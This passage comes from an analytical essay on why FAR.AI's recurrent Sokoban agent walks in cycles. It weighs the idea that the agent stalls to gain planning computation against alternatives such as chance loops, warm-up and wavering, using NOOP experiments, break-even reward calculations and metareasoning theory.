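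It is also unclear why the agent stops cycling when it does. At 0.96 points per step, a six-move cycle raises F1 from 51% to about 57%, far below the comparison group's 68%, so on average the agent starts on the boxes while its plan is still comparatively bad. Perhaps it only needs to settle the first few pushes, whereas F1 covers every push until the end of the episode. The average may also mix cycles in which the plan suddenly improves with others in which it doesn't.

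### Agents that are allowed to wait

FAR.AI's original agent has no wait action. If it cycles to gain time, an agent that can wait more easily should cycle less.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by training new agents with a NOOP as a fifth action. They penalized the NOOP by various amounts between 0.05 and 0.1, and kept the penalty for an ordinary move at 0.1. They trained with three random seeds for 800 million steps, about 40% of the original agent's training.

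As the penalty for the NOOP fell, the agents used it more and made fewer cyclic moves. The total time they spent on the two stayed roughly constant. So NOOPs and cycles replace each other, as we would expect if the agent gets the same benefit from both. If the cycles came from clumsy navigation, for example, it would be hard to explain why the NOOP penalty affected them.

This test has an advantage over the substitution experiments because the agents, rather than the researchers, decided when to wait and for how long. They spent about the same total time waiting and walking in circles at different penalties.

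The constant total is a little surprising, given that waiting was penalized half as much. A possible reason is that each NOOP still delays every later reward by a step, and the benefit of extra ticks may run out after the first few.

The new agents solved between 60% and 70% of levels, depending on the penalty for a NOOP. The original agent solved 66.6% of the medium levels after 500 million steps of training and 70.4% after a billion. Letting agents wait with little penalty therefore didn't make them noticeably better at solving levels, which makes sense if they didn't use the waiting to get more computation overall.

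The agents in this experiment differ from the one in the opening episode, and they had far more practice with unchanged pictures during training. The result also fits both mechanisms that might explain pacing. A network with an internal signal that its plan is unfinished would learn to respond to it with the harmless action that training penalized least. A network that merely dithers when no move stands out could learn to dither with NOOPs, if training favored them over pacing.

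### Looking for a sign of pacing inside the network

One result fits less well with the idea that the agent walks in circles deliberately. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to tell from the hidden state whether the agent was currently in a cycle, and it reached an F1 score of only 31.0%. This probe received the hidden state for the whole board (6,400 numbers per layer), while the box-direction probe uses one square at a time.

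A probe that always answers "yes" would have an F1 score of 12.8%. Its recall would be perfect and its precision would equal the share of steps that belong to cycles, so the score implies that this share is about 7%. The trained probe did better but was still wrong much of the time, and the researchers conclude that the network does not represent whether it is in a cycle.

That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the result supports, for two reasons. First, a step is labeled as the start of a cycle only if the agent later comes back, so to recognize it the network would have to represent its own intention to return. Second, and more seriously, the training data leave out the first five steps of every episode, when most cycles begin. The probe therefore had to learn mainly from later cycles, which may have other causes.

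Even a perfect version of this probe wouldn't show which mechanism is at work, because a network could respond to a signal that its plan is incomplete without recording that the agent is walking in circles. To test for that signal, researchers could train a probe to predict how good the current plan is, then edit the hidden state to falsely indicate a finished plan and see whether the agent stops circling.

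The researchers describe the agent as "deliberately" going in cycles to get more time to think. The substitution tests and the NOOP experiment give this real support if "deliberately" means only that training has shaped the agent to stall when more computation would help. The word could also mean that the network keeps track of the fact that it is stalling, but there was little sign of this in the one direct test.

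### Cycles without a purpose

Taufeeque and colleagues accept that some of the cycles could be accidental. Some examples from their own work show how a cycle can arise without any use for the extra ticks. The agent that keeps swapping two boxes on the same target returns to the same positions again and again, but more time doesn't help it. After the agent has ruined a level, it may push against a wall for the rest of the episode, and under the bare definition that is a cycle too. (Merging limits the effect of such episodes on the count, because a hundred idle steps in a row make one long cycle.)

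One case, in a small level the researchers built by hand, is harder to classify. The level has a single box next to its target, and two equally good paths lead to the box, one on the left and one on the right. The agent sets off to the right. Over its first three moves, the path decoded from its hidden state grows until it reaches the box. The agent then walks back to where it started and takes the left path instead.

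The researchers could prevent this by editing the hidden state. When they added one of the two paths to the hidden state on the first step only, the agent followed that path to the end without turning back. This is a rare direct test of the pacing hypothesis's prediction that the walking should stop if the network gets a plan some other way.

But the agent already had a good path when it turned round, and the one it took instead was no better. Although the cycle came from an unsettled plan, consistent with the hypothesis, the ticks it provided didn't help the agent. In a log of the game, this walk would look the same as one that saved the agent from a fatal push. Nobody knows how many of the 13,702 cycles were similarly unhelpful.

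### Work since the original tests

As of late 2026, no independent group appears to have repeated FAR.AI's tests on cycles. In their 2025 paper on path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues cite the earlier results and say the agent "often pauses for a few steps before acting". "Often" overstates the frequency if the agent makes no cycle on at least 72% of medium levels. The paper is mainly about the agent's planning mechanism and doesn't include a new test of pacing.

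The path channels offer a better way to compare plans inside and outside cycles, because reading them doesn't require a probe that might have learned from the wrong steps. Editing the channels for box movements changed the agent's next move in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for edits based on the earlier probe. Researchers could now use these channels to repeat the comparison, matching cases by how complete the plan was at the start.

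An independent group has since trained its own Sokoban agents, with an architecture inspired by the DRC. The group's paper, *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, doesn't examine cycles, but it notes that an agent can refine its plan while it walks down a corridor, because easy moves that it has to make anyway give the network time to prepare for harder ones. This agrees with FAR.AI's finding that plans also improve outside cycles, by 0.60 points per step on the hard levels.

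Pacing might also explain why cycles are fairly uncommon. If the nearest useful box is eight steps away, the network gets 24 ticks on the way there and may not need to waste a move. If the box is right next to the player, the agent has to push it, walk away or stall. If pacing is the right explanation, cycles should be most frequent on levels where the player starts close to a box. Anyone with FAR.AI's published agent could check this from the game logs.

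The newer agents allow another test. If agents stall because their plans are unfinished, the two-layer agent, whose early plans are less complete, should make more cycles than the four-layer agent in the first few steps. The difference should shrink as its plan becomes as complete as the four-layer agent's.

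## When a wasted move pays for itself

Most of the Sokoban agent's early cycles disappear when the network gets extra computation without having to move. This suggests that the cycles are useful, but training will preserve them only if the extra ticks increase reward by more than the wasted moves reduce it through penalties and delay. On most levels, the gain is probably too small.

### The value of computation

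Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald studied when a program should stop thinking and act in the late 1980s, long before anyone trained a network on Sokoban. They called their approach metareasoning, or reasoning about which reasoning to do. The rule that Russell (2013) gives in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, a paper first published in 1990, has two steps:

1. Of all the computations available, carry out the one with the highest expected net value, which is its expected benefit minus its cost. Repeat until no computation has a positive net value.
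2. Make the move that now looks best.

A computation has a benefit only if it might change the move. Suppose the best move so far has an estimated value of α, and a further computation would revise the estimate for a rival move. The expected benefit is

E(Δ) = ∫ p(x)(x − α) dx, taken over all x above α,

where p(x) is the probability density of the rival's revised value. Say the best move is worth 5, and the computation will revise the rival to 7 with a probability of one quarter and to 3 otherwise. In the first case the program switches and gains 2 points. In the second it keeps its original move and gains nothing. The expected benefit is therefore 0.5, and the computation is worth doing if it costs less than that. If the rival could never rise above 5, the computation would be worthless, however much it taught the program about the rival.

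The rule worked well in the board game Othello. Russell tested a program that used the rule by playing it against alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips branches that can't affect the choice of move. The program won six of eight games when alpha-beta searched six moves deep. Eight games are too few to rank the players, but the program examined about 76,000 positions to alpha-beta's 4.6 million, a roughly sixtyfold saving in computation.

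In an earlier version of the program, Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, valued each computation as if it were the last before the move, and they showed that this assumption doesn't hold in general. In the Sokoban network, for example, one extra step may leave a route unfinished and the next move unchanged, while six steps complete the route and reveal a better first push. An agent that valued each step separately might never start a pause that is worthwhile as a whole.

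Training can push the Sokoban agent towards the same behavior, even though it wasn't built to follow any such rule. The learning algorithm Guez and colleagues describe makes an action more likely when the return that follows is higher than the network's own estimate, and less likely when the return is lower. If stepping away from a box tends to lead to better results than expected, the agent will do it more often in similar hidden states, without having to calculate the value of a pause.

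### The break-even condition

Let V₀ be the return the agent can expect if it acts now. Let Vₖ be the return it can expect after pausing for k steps, measured from the end of the pause. The agent pays the step penalty c at every step of the pause, and the discount factor γ shrinks each successive payment, so the penalties add up to

c + γc + γ²c + … + γᵏ⁻¹c = c(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ).

Everything the agent earns afterwards arrives k steps later, which multiplies its value by γᵏ. The pause pays for itself if

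γᵏ·Vₖ − c(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) > V₀.

In FAR.AI's version of the game, the penalty per step, c, is 0.1 and the discount factor, γ, is 0.97. For a pause of six steps, γ⁶ is about 0.833, so the agent loses 0.56 points in discounted penalties and 16.7% of the value of all later rewards. The total loss is therefore larger when the later rewards are worth more.

### A worked example

To turn this into a solve rate, we need values for solved and failed levels. The following figures are an illustration, not measurements.

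Suppose that in a solved level the boxes reach their targets on moves 10, 18, 25 and 32. After discounting, the rewards come to 6.12 points and the penalties to 2.08, for a total of about 4.04. Suppose that in a failed level the agent places three boxes on the same schedule and then incurs penalties until a time limit of 120 steps. The discounted rewards are then 1.84 points and the penalties 3.25, for a total of about −1.41.

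Without extra thinking, the agent solves 76.6% of the medium levels, so its expected return is

V₀ = 0.766 × 4.04 − 0.234 × 1.41 ≈ 2.77.

For a six-step pause to break even, V₆ has to reach (2.77 + 0.56)/0.833, or about 4.0, which is almost the value of a level the agent is certain to solve. The agent's chance of solving the level would have to rise by about 22 percentage points, from 76.6% to about 99%. When the experimenters gave it six free steps, its solve rate rose by less than 5 points. If those six steps counted as ordinary steps on every level and gave the same benefit, its expected return would fall from about 2.8 to about 2.0.

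The increase needed depends heavily on how likely the agent is to solve the level without pausing:

| Chance of solving without a pause | Increase needed for a two-step pause | Increase needed for a six-step pause |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 points | 7 points |
| 25% | 4 points | 12 points |
| 50% | 5 points | 17 points |
| 76.6% | 7 points | 22 points |
| 90% | 8 points | impossible |

The shortest cycle that involves walking takes two steps, and on an average medium level it would have to raise the solve rate by 7 points to be worthwhile. No number of free steps that FAR.AI tested on medium levels raised it by more than 4.7 points. A single push against a wall takes one step and would need a gain of about 3.5 points, so it could be worthwhile on average only if one extra step provided most of the benefit of six.

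On a level the agent is bound to fail, a six-step pause is worthwhile if it creates even a 7% chance of success. The agent would incur penalties until the time limit anyway, so it loses only some value from the boxes it places later than it otherwise would. Pausing on the right levels can therefore raise the agent's return considerably, even though pausing on every level would lower it.

The illustration makes pausing look worse than it is, for two reasons. First, it leaves out the fact that extra thinking can also shorten a solution. A two-step pause that saves three moves later saves a step overall, even if the chance of success stays the same. In FAR.AI's test, free steps shortened solutions far more often than they lengthened them. Second, the measured gain comes from an agent that already stalls at times, so it understates how much extra computation would help one that never does.

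The assumed solution length has the opposite effect. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues report an average undiscounted return of 4.52 on the medium levels, but the illustration implies about 6.2. Real solutions are therefore probably longer than 32 moves. If they took 50 moves, with the box placements spread out in proportion, the average would be about 4.8. In that case, even a guaranteed solution wouldn't make up for six wasted moves on an average level, because the reward for finishing would come so late.

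### Rational haste

The idea of a bounded optimum also comes from Russell and Wefald. Furcy (1999), summarizing their 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*, describes bounded optimal agents as those that act as well as their limited computational resources allow. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that the Sokoban agent's haste could be optimal in roughly this sense.

The worked example supports this suggestion for the average medium level. It also shows that the step penalty, which the researchers give as the reason for haste, explains only part of that haste. If we keep the penalty but set γ to 1, so that later rewards count in full, a solved level scores 10.8 points and a failed one −9. Six wasted moves lower the score by 0.6, and raising the solve rate by about 3 percentage points is enough to make up for that. The free steps raised it by more. Pausing on every level could therefore raise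 the agent's undiscounted score while lowering the discounted return that training maximizes.

Guez and colleagues chose a discount factor of 0.97 because it made training more stable, though they note that it slightly reduced the best performance they observed. Some of the agent's haste may therefore come from this choice rather than from Sokoban itself. Retraining the agent with a discount factor closer to 1 would be a simple way to test this, though training might become less stable.

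The agents that Guez and colleagues trained had a step penalty of only 0.01, but the lower penalty does not make pausing more worthwhile on average. It cuts the penalties for a six-step pause from 0.56 to about 0.06, but it also raises the value of both solved and failed levels. A solved level is now worth about 5.9, so the 16.7% loss from delay is larger. A failed level is worth about 1.5 instead of −1.4, because the agent keeps most of its reward for the three boxes, so rescuing a level is worth less. At the same starting solve rate, a pause would have to raise the solve rate by nearly 24 percentage points to make up for the delay, slightly more than the 23.4 points left before the agent solves everything.

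### Knowing when to pause

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues speculate that the agent gets better during training at detecting when it needs to pace. Its cycles are fairly uncommon and tend to begin when its plan is poor, which would fit that idea.

The agent would need to be even more selective about pausing on unfiltered levels, the kind it trained on. It solves 99.3% of the unfiltered test levels, which leaves few failures to prevent, so a six-step pause on an average level could increase reward only by shortening the solution. Any reward for stalling would have to come mainly from a small group of difficult levels, or from avoiding detours through better planning.

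It's also possible that the agent acquired the habit early in training, when pausing was worthwhile more often. A network fails many more levels at that stage, and the table shows how much less a pause has to help to be worthwhile when failure is likely. But the agent could only have used the extra ticks once it had learned a computation that benefits from them. If it learned one and still failed often for a while afterwards, training might have established the habit then and gradually confined it to the levels where pausing was still worthwhile.

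A low rate of cycling doesn't show that the agent picks the right levels, because an agent that cycled on a random quarter of them would also have a low rate. To test this, researchers could block the cycles and compare the agent's return on the levels where it normally cycles, with and without the block. If the agent cycles where it helps, blocking should lower its return, even after counting the moves saved.

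### Thinking as an action

The calculation so far assumes that the agent plays better after a pause. Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, examine where this advantage can come from and when training will lead an agent to use it. Model-free methods learn from rewards without using a model to predict what each action will do.

Their starting point is the Markov decision process, or MDP, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a rule p for how actions change the state, a reward function r and a discount factor γ. A "thought MDP" adds a set of thought states T, a set of thought actions C and a rule for how thought actions change the thought state. At each step, the agent sees both the state s of the environment and its own thought state τ, and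 it chooses one action from either set:

- If it chooses an ordinary action, the environment changes, the agent receives a reward, and τ stays the same.
- If it chooses a thought action, τ changes, the environment stays the same, and the reward is zero.

Thinking has no direct penalty in this model, but it takes a step, so later rewards are discounted more. Hanna and Corrado point out that the discount could be milder for thinking if it takes less time than acting. In Sokoban, however, a wasted move takes as long as a useful one.

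The DRC doesn't fit the model perfectly. Its hidden state serves as τ but changes with every move, so the agent thinks while it acts. Hanna and Corrado mention a somewhat closer variant, in which the agent chooses an ordinary action and a thought action together. They also distinguish their subject from the work of Guez and colleagues, where thinking is computation inside the network rather than an action the agent chooses. Pacing would combine the two, because the agent would choose a move to get the computation that comes with it.

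### Why an optimal agent never thinks

Hanna and Corrado prove that an optimal policy for a thought MDP never takes a thought action. If one did, and thought for k steps in some state before acting from thought state τ′, its value at the start would be γᵏ times its value in τ′. But a policy can assign any action to any combination of environment state and thought state, so another policy could immediately act as the first one does from τ′ and get the full value. The first policy therefore could not have been optimal.

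This argument assumes that the agent could have the right answer ready in every state, so it doesn't show that pacing is irrational for the Sokoban agent. A network as small as the DRC doesn't store an answer for every state, and it may find some answers only after more ticks. Hanna and Corrado themselves suggest that thinking might be more useful to agents with limited capacity, and leave the question for future work.

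Even in their model, training can produce thinking on the way to an optimal policy. They show this for policy iteration, a procedure that first works out the value of the current policy in every state and then switches each state to the action that looks best, assuming the old policy applies afterwards. For the procedure to replace an ordinary action with a thought that leads from τ to τ′, the current policy must satisfy

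γ·v(s, τ′) > v(s, τ),

where v is the expected return. This is the break-even condition again, with a pause of one step and a penalty of zero. Thinking becomes attractive when the agent already behaves better in one thought state than in another, and when the difference is large enough to make up for the delay. The new thought state also has to beat every ordinary action the agent could switch to, so the inequality is necessary but not sufficient.

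If the procedure selects several thoughts in a row, each must lead to a better thought state than the last. The agent stops thinking when another thought would improve its prospects by less than the delay would reduce them. Russell and Wefald's programs stop for the same reason, but they estimate the benefit explicitly before each computation.

The behavior can be temporary, as a small example shows. An agent is in a corridor of ten squares with a reward at the right-hand end. At first, it always walks left in one thought state and right in the other. After one round of policy iteration, an agent in the left-walking state switches thought states before it moves. After four rounds, it walks straight to the reward if it is close but still switches first if it is far away. After ten rounds, it walks right from every square without switching.

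The result depends on the policy the agent starts with. If both thought states led to equally bad behavior, the agent would have no reason to move between them. The starting policy also affects how often the agent discovers rewards by chance. Suppose an untrained agent would reach its goal once in a thousand attempts in one thought state and once in ten in another. If it switches to the better state 5% of the time, its chance of switching and then reaching the goal is 1 in 200, five times its chance of reaching the goal from the first state. Hanna and Corrado prove that an advantage of this kind lowers an upper bound on how hard the problem is to learn.

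The benefit of thinking steps shrinks on medium Sokoban levels, much like in the corridor, where the agent learns to do immediately what it once had to think about. But on hard levels the benefit keeps growing. A limited network may never learn to find the right move immediately every time on these levels, so thinking could remain worthwhile indefinitely.

### Two experiments on thinking

Hanna and Corrado first tested whether language models meet the condition for thinking to emerge. They asked eleven open models to add five four-digit numbers, with and without intermediate sums in the prompt. Including the sums raised accuracy from at most 7.2% to between 28.5% and 96.1%, depending on the model.

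This shows that some thought states are far better than others, as the condition requires. But the researchers wrote the intermediate sums themselves, so the models only had to add the last number to a correct total. The experiment doesn't show how often a model would produce the right sums on its own, and the researchers didn't train the models afterward. It's evidence that training would have useful thought states to reinforce if the models found them.

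In the other experiment, the researchers did train an agent, on a five-by-five grid. It could move in four directions or output "A", "B" or "C", and the letters had no effect on the grid. The agent first learned to imitate a player that headed for the lower right corner after an "A" and for the upper left after a "B". The researchers then rewarded it for visiting the lower right corner and then the upper left, a task it had never seen.

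The agent learned this much faster than an otherwise identical one that couldn't output letters. It eventually learned to output an "A", walk to the first corner, output a "B" and walk to the second. Thought actions fell from about 30% of its steps to about 15%, which is roughly the two per episode this strategy needs. Agents that hadn't learned from the player beforehand never learned the task, with or without letters.

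The pretrained agent without letters, the more interesting case for pacing, also began to learn, which surprised the researchers. They found that ordinary moves could have some of the same effect as the letters. After two or three moves down in a row, the agent tended to keep heading for the lower right corner. It had no dedicated way to change its internal state, but it could use its movements instead, much as the Sokoban agent may walk because it has no wait action. Unlike a cycle, though, the downward moves also brought the agent closer to its goal. The letters also activated a skill the pretrained agent already had, rather than giving it time to work out a new plan.

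### Postponing a loss

Hanna and Corrado's proof that an optimal agent never thinks assumes that rewards are never negative, but Sokoban has negative rewards. They need this assumption because thinking has a reward of zero in their model. If every ordinary action led to a loss, the agent would do best to think forever.

Discounting gives an agent an incentive to delay a loss even when it can't avoid it. Suppose an agent expects a return of −10 if it acts now. If it can think for six steps without penalty and then does the same thing, with a discount factor of 0.97, the loss counts as only −8.3. The agent has gained 1.7 points without improving its plan. To an observer, this delay could look the same as stopping to consider a difficult decision.

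In Sokoban every move has a penalty, so it's worth asking whether the agent might stall for this reason. Setting Vₖ equal to V₀ in the break-even condition gives the answer. A pause that improves nothing pays only if

V₀ < −c/(1 − γ).

With FAR.AI's figures, the right-hand side is −3.33, the discounted value of a 0.1 penalty at every step forever. An agent that wanders until the time limit does slightly better. It would gain by postponing only if it expected something worse than wandering, such as pushing several boxes off their targets. Because wasted and useful moves have the same penalty, postponement is unlikely to explain the original agent's cycles.

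This reasoning applies more easily to the retrained agents, which could wait for a penalty as low as 0.05. With that penalty, the expected return below which waiting is better rises to −1.67. An agent that has ruined a level early on and will place no more boxes can expect about −3 if it keeps moving, so it should wait because waiting loses less reward. When Garriga-Alonso and colleagues counted cycles and waiting in these agents, they left out cycles after the last box placed in a level. An agent in a locked level goes in circles until time runs out, and they wanted to keep the time limit from dominating the count. The exclusion should also remove most of the waiting that only saves penalties, because until the last box is placed, the agent still has a reward to earn, and delaying that reward makes it worth less.

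## Other explanations for stalling

Extra computation can be worth a wasted move, but the Sokoban agent may waste moves for other reasons. It might walk in circles by accident, because its memory takes a few steps to settle, or because it has already lost the level. Some of these explanations conflict with FAR.AI's results, while others fit them about as well as the explanation that the agent paces to gain computation.

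### Loops that happen by chance

The network gives each of the four moves a probability. Taufeeque and colleagues trained it with a small bonus for keeping those probabilities spread out, a common way to keep an agent exploring. If two moves are about equally likely, the agent may step left and then right just by chance, and the log will contain a cycle.

Most cycles start in the first five steps of an episode, and six thinking steps beforehand remove about three quarters of those. If the cycles were chance loops, they should occur throughout the episode, and thinking steps shouldn't prevent them.

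The test in which the agent stands still in place of a cycle is weaker evidence against chance, because an agent that often moved at random would probably not repeat an accidental loop on a second run, with or without free steps. But this agent doesn't seem random enough for that to matter much. In at least 60% of cases, the two runs matched for 30 steps afterwards, whereas only about 55% would have matched for that long if they had even a 2% chance of diverging at each step. To settle the question, the researchers could rerun the levels without free steps and count how many cycles recur.

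They also point out that the ResNet almost never goes in cycles, even though it plays worse than the DRC. They conclude that their training was long enough to remove loops that do serious harm, and probably also loops that do moderate harm. However, a loop harms the ResNet far more than the DRC, because the ResNet has no memory and can get trapped in a single loop until time runs out. With the rewards from the worked example above, the ResNet loses about 7 points if it gets trapped in a level it would have solved, while the DRC loses about 0.4 from a two-step loop. Training could easily remove the ResNet's loops and leave some of the DRC's.

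Some of the DRC's cycles are probably accidents. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that accidents make up a larger share of the cycles in the smaller DRC(1,1), because free steps remove a smaller part of its early cycles. But DRC(1,1) makes only one tick per step, so six free steps give it six ticks, compared with eighteen for the larger network. Its plans may still be unfinished after those steps.

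### A network that is still warming up

The hidden state is blank at the start of every episode, so a recurrent network can behave erratically for the first few steps, until that state reaches its usual range. This would make the agent wander early and then stop on its own. Free steps would also remove the wandering, even if the network never planned anything. This account explains the two findings that are the clearest evidence against chance.

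The idea that the blank starting state causes cycles fits other findings less well. Every level starts from the same blank state, yet at least 72% of medium levels contain no cycle. The blank state may cause cycles only on certain layouts, but that would leave unexplained why those layouts are affected.

Many cycles also start too late for settling to explain them. The slides *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans* give a median starting step of 4 and a mean of 8.3, so the later half of the cycles must start, on average, between steps 13 and 17. The network has run about 40 ticks by then, which should be plenty of time to settle.

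The difference between plans inside and outside cycles is also hard to explain by warming up. The researchers matched those moments by time step, so the network had run for equally long in both groups, but its plans were still 17 points worse on the hard levels when a cycle was about to start.

Finally, episodes lasted at most 120 steps during training, so in two billion steps the network started from a blank state more than 16 million times. If the blank state regularly led to useless moves, training had many opportunities to correct this. Warming up may contribute to the earliest cycles, but it is unlikely to explain most of them.

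### Deeper features instead of a plan

Extra ticks effectively make the network deeper, since each step adds nine layers of computation. Deeper networks can usually recognize more complicated features of an image. Perhaps the agent stalls because it needs more computation to recognize what is on the board, and not to look ahead.

Behavior alone can't rule out that a network stalls because it needs more layers to read a difficult board. Such a network would do better with free steps, cycle less after them and switch to low-penalty NOOPs, just like a network that needs time to plan.

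A simpler network finds paths through mazes by repeated processing, without comparing plans. The forum post *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a network that learned from solved 9 by 9 mazes and was then applied to a 33 by 33 maze. A square with walls on three sides can't be on the path unless it is the start or the exit. Dead-end filling treats each such square as a wall, which can turn the next square into a dead end, and repeats this until only the path is left. Long dead ends take more passes, so the method needs more time on larger mazes even though it never compares routes.

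The Sokoban network's hidden state represents future moves as well as the current board. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's activations from basic features of the level, and the correlation stayed below 20%. When they added the future movements of the boxes and the agent, the correlation for the box-movement channels averaged 66.4%. Editing these channels also changes what the agent does, so the "features" that the extra ticks produce include a description of future pushes that the agent acts on, which is a plan by the definition used here. The objection is therefore stronger against the claim that the network searches than against the claim that it plans.

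A narrower version of the objection is that information needs time to cross the board. The network's filters cover only a small area, so a first move may depend only on what is nearby. In their earlier paper, Taufeeque and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that this is the main cause. The DRC has a pooling shortcut that spreads information quickly, and the ResNet takes in a much larger area in a single pass but still plays worse. They call this evidence weak, which seems right, because the shortcut carries only a summary and the ResNet may play worse for many other reasons.

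Extra steps could also help by switching the agent from one existing skill to another. The letters in Hanna and Corrado's grid experiment worked this way, so a trained agent has been shown to spend time on useless actions without using them to work out a plan. The Sokoban network might similarly use its first ticks to switch from hasty to more careful play. That would explain why free steps make the network less greedy, but not why its decoded routes grow longer with each tick.

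### Two equally good routes

In the small hand-built level where the agent set off towards a box, turned back and took another path, it wasted six moves, because either path would have worked. Adding one of the paths to its hidden state on the first step was enough to prevent this.

Taufeeque and colleagues then built a similar level in which the box had two equally good routes to its target. Editing the agent's own walking path no longer had much effect, but editing the box's route made the agent commit. So the agent can be undecided about either its own path or the box's route, and the edit has to target whichever is undecided.

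In their later work on path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues found that a bias in the weights can determine which of two such routes suppresses the other. The connections that reinforce "down" are slightly stronger than those that reinforce "right", so the "down" route suppresses the "right" one.

Free steps would help a network that represents two routes for the same box, because they give it time to settle on one before the agent moves. Representing both routes could also explain the poor probe scores at the start of a cycle, since the network would mark pushes that never happen.

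But ties between shortest paths are too common to explain the cycles on their own. An agent that has to walk two squares right and two squares down across open floor has six shortest paths, and it usually takes one without turning back. Turning back probably requires routes that separate early, for example around opposite sides of a wall.

Wavering is closely related to pacing, since in both cases the network hasn't settled on a plan. The extra ticks should lead to a better solution on average if the agent is pacing, but if it is wavering between equally good routes, they only end the wavering, and it would have done better to pick either route at once.

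### Lost levels and undone work

The agent may also walk in circles until time runs out because it has already lost the level. FAR.AI's researchers left such cycles out of the NOOP experiment, and they can't make up most of the 13,702 cycles in the main count either. The agent failed about 11,700 medium levels if the researchers ran all 50,000. If each failure had added one long cycle to the count, most cycles would come from lost levels, and the typical cycle would start late. But half start by step 4, and the agent takes more than six steps on average to place its first box. One early push can ruin a level, but this is unlikely to have happened before most of the early cycles.

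The agent may also behave as if the level were lost when it isn't. If its first plan is very poor, the network may predict a low return for every action, and the agent may idle. Free steps would improve the plan, raise the predicted return and end the idling. This explanation fits most of the cycle tests.

A low expected return could also encourage the agent to postpone a loss. But postponing helps only when the expected return is below the threshold of about −3.3 points worked out earlier, and it should rarely be that low at the start of a level.

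Other cycles occur because the agent undoes its own work, as in the level where it keeps swapping two boxes on the same target. Taufeeque and colleagues compare this to Sussman's anomaly, a classic problem for planning programs that deal with one goal at a time. Suppose block C lies on block A, B stands beside them, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. If the program puts A on B first, it has to take A off again before it can put B on C. If it puts B on C first, it has to take B off again to reach A.

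The agent isn't exploiting the reward scheme by swapping boxes. Pushing a box off a target loses 1 point. Pushing another box onto a target earns the point back, but later, when it counts for less, and the agent also loses reward with every move in between. It would lose less by leaving the first box in place and idling.

The mistake may come from how routes compete. A direction suppresses the other directions at the same square. If both boxes approach the target from the same side, their routes use the same direction on the last squares, so neither would suppress the other there.

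It should be easy to find out how much this adds to the count. A game log shows whether a box moved during a cycle, so researchers could count cycles in which a box moved separately from those in which none did, such as the agent's walk in the opening episode.

### Looking around and holding back

In a maze where an agent sees only the squares next to it, walking down a corridor and back can be useful. The agent returns to the same place, which a log would record as a cycle, but it now knows that the corridor is a dead end. Hanna and Corrado make a related distinction between actions that help an agent remember what it has seen and thoughts that change how it will act.

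The Sokoban agent has no hidden information to find, because every picture shows the whole board. Free steps replace most of the cycles even though they only repeat the same picture, so those cycles can't have been a search for information.

Even so, walking affects the network differently from standing still. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network starts route fragments beside the agent's current position and removes parts of the plan as the agent moves through them. Walking might therefore rearrange a plan in ways that repeating the same picture doesn't. This could partly explain why the agent is more likely to cycle after standing still than after a real cycle.

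Training might also have taught the agent to hesitate before pushes in general, because pushes can be fatal. When Taufeeque and colleagues edited the agent's hidden state to call for a push that would strand a box against a wall, the agent didn't make the push. This shows that the agent rejects some fatal pushes, but not that it hesitates before pushes in general.

Two results count against a general reluctance to push. Free steps make more difference than we would expect from such a reluctance, since a push is just as irreversible after six free steps as before them. The agent also often pushes too early. On levels that it solves only with thinking time, it places its first box about four steps earlier without that time than in the successful solution. A reluctance that faded as the plan improved would fit the evidence better, but that would itself be a form of pacing.

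### How the explanations compare

| Explanation | Most cycles start early | Free steps remove most early cycles | Cheaper NOOPs replace cycles | Plans are worse when cycles start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished plan (pacing) | fits | fits | fits | fits |
| Chance | against | against | against | neutral |
| Warming up from a blank state | fits | fits | fits | against |
| Deeper features | fits | fits | fits | fits |
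| Wavering between equal routes | fits | fits | fits | fits |
| Giving up on a lost level | against | against | fits | neutral |
| Postponing a penalty | against | against | fits | neutral |
| Gathering information | fits | against | against | fits |
| General reluctance to push | fits | against | fits | neutral |
| Undoing its own work | against | against | against | neutral |

The entries apply to each explanation as an account of most cycles. Several explanations could each cover a few.

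Free steps distinguish planning from chance, but not from warming up or from deeper features. Planning, warming up and deeper features all need only ticks, so they work the same whether the agent walks or stands still.

The NOOP experiment shows that the agent's idling is flexible, because the agent switches to another harmless action when that action carries a smaller penalty. But this result, too, leaves the purpose of the idling unclear, because an agent that was settling its memory, was undecided, or was only delaying a loss would also do best to idle in whatever way carried the smallest penalty.

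### Experiments that could separate them

The experiments below are proposals, although two of them have close published relatives.

To test for warming up, researchers could show the network an unrelated board, with walls and floor but no boxes, for six steps before the real level begins. If the network only needs time to settle, the early cycles should disappear, as they do with ordinary thinking steps. If it needs time to work on the level, most of them should remain. An empty board is unlike anything in training and might leave the hidden state in an unusual condition, so a second version of the test should use ordinary levels instead.

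Another approach is to let the agent walk its cycle and then reset only the path channels, which hold the plan. Under the pacing hypothesis, the agent should then often start another cycle or play worse. If the cycle only gave the network time to settle, the agent should carry on normally. Resetting the whole hidden state would be uninformative, because the board and the memory would both be exactly as they were before the cycle, and an agent that always takes its most probable move would have to repeat it.

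In a related published test, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the path channels' stored values, and the solve rate fell sharply. They measured success across whole levels, but not the effect on cycling. Resetting the values at the end of each cycle would connect the two measures.

The most direct test of the pacing hypothesis would be to give the agent a finished plan. Researchers could give the network enough thinking steps to plan a level, save the path channels, and copy them into a fresh run of the same level, with the other channels starting blank. If unfinished plans cause the cycles, the copied plan should remove about as many cycles as the thinking steps did. If warming up or a reluctance to push causes them, the agent should keep cycling. Researchers could also run the opposite test by copying everything except the path channels.

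Two published results suggest that this is feasible. A single edit ended the wavering in the hand-built level, and in another experiment the network continued and completed routes that the researchers had put into its starting state. Editing the box-movement and agent-movement channels together also changed the agent's next move as intended in 88.1% of cases.

A test with a complete but wrong plan would be even more revealing. If the agent stops cycling and carries out the plan, then having a plan that stands out is enough to end the stalling, whether or not the plan is good. If the agent keeps cycling, the network may be able to detect that the plan is wrong.

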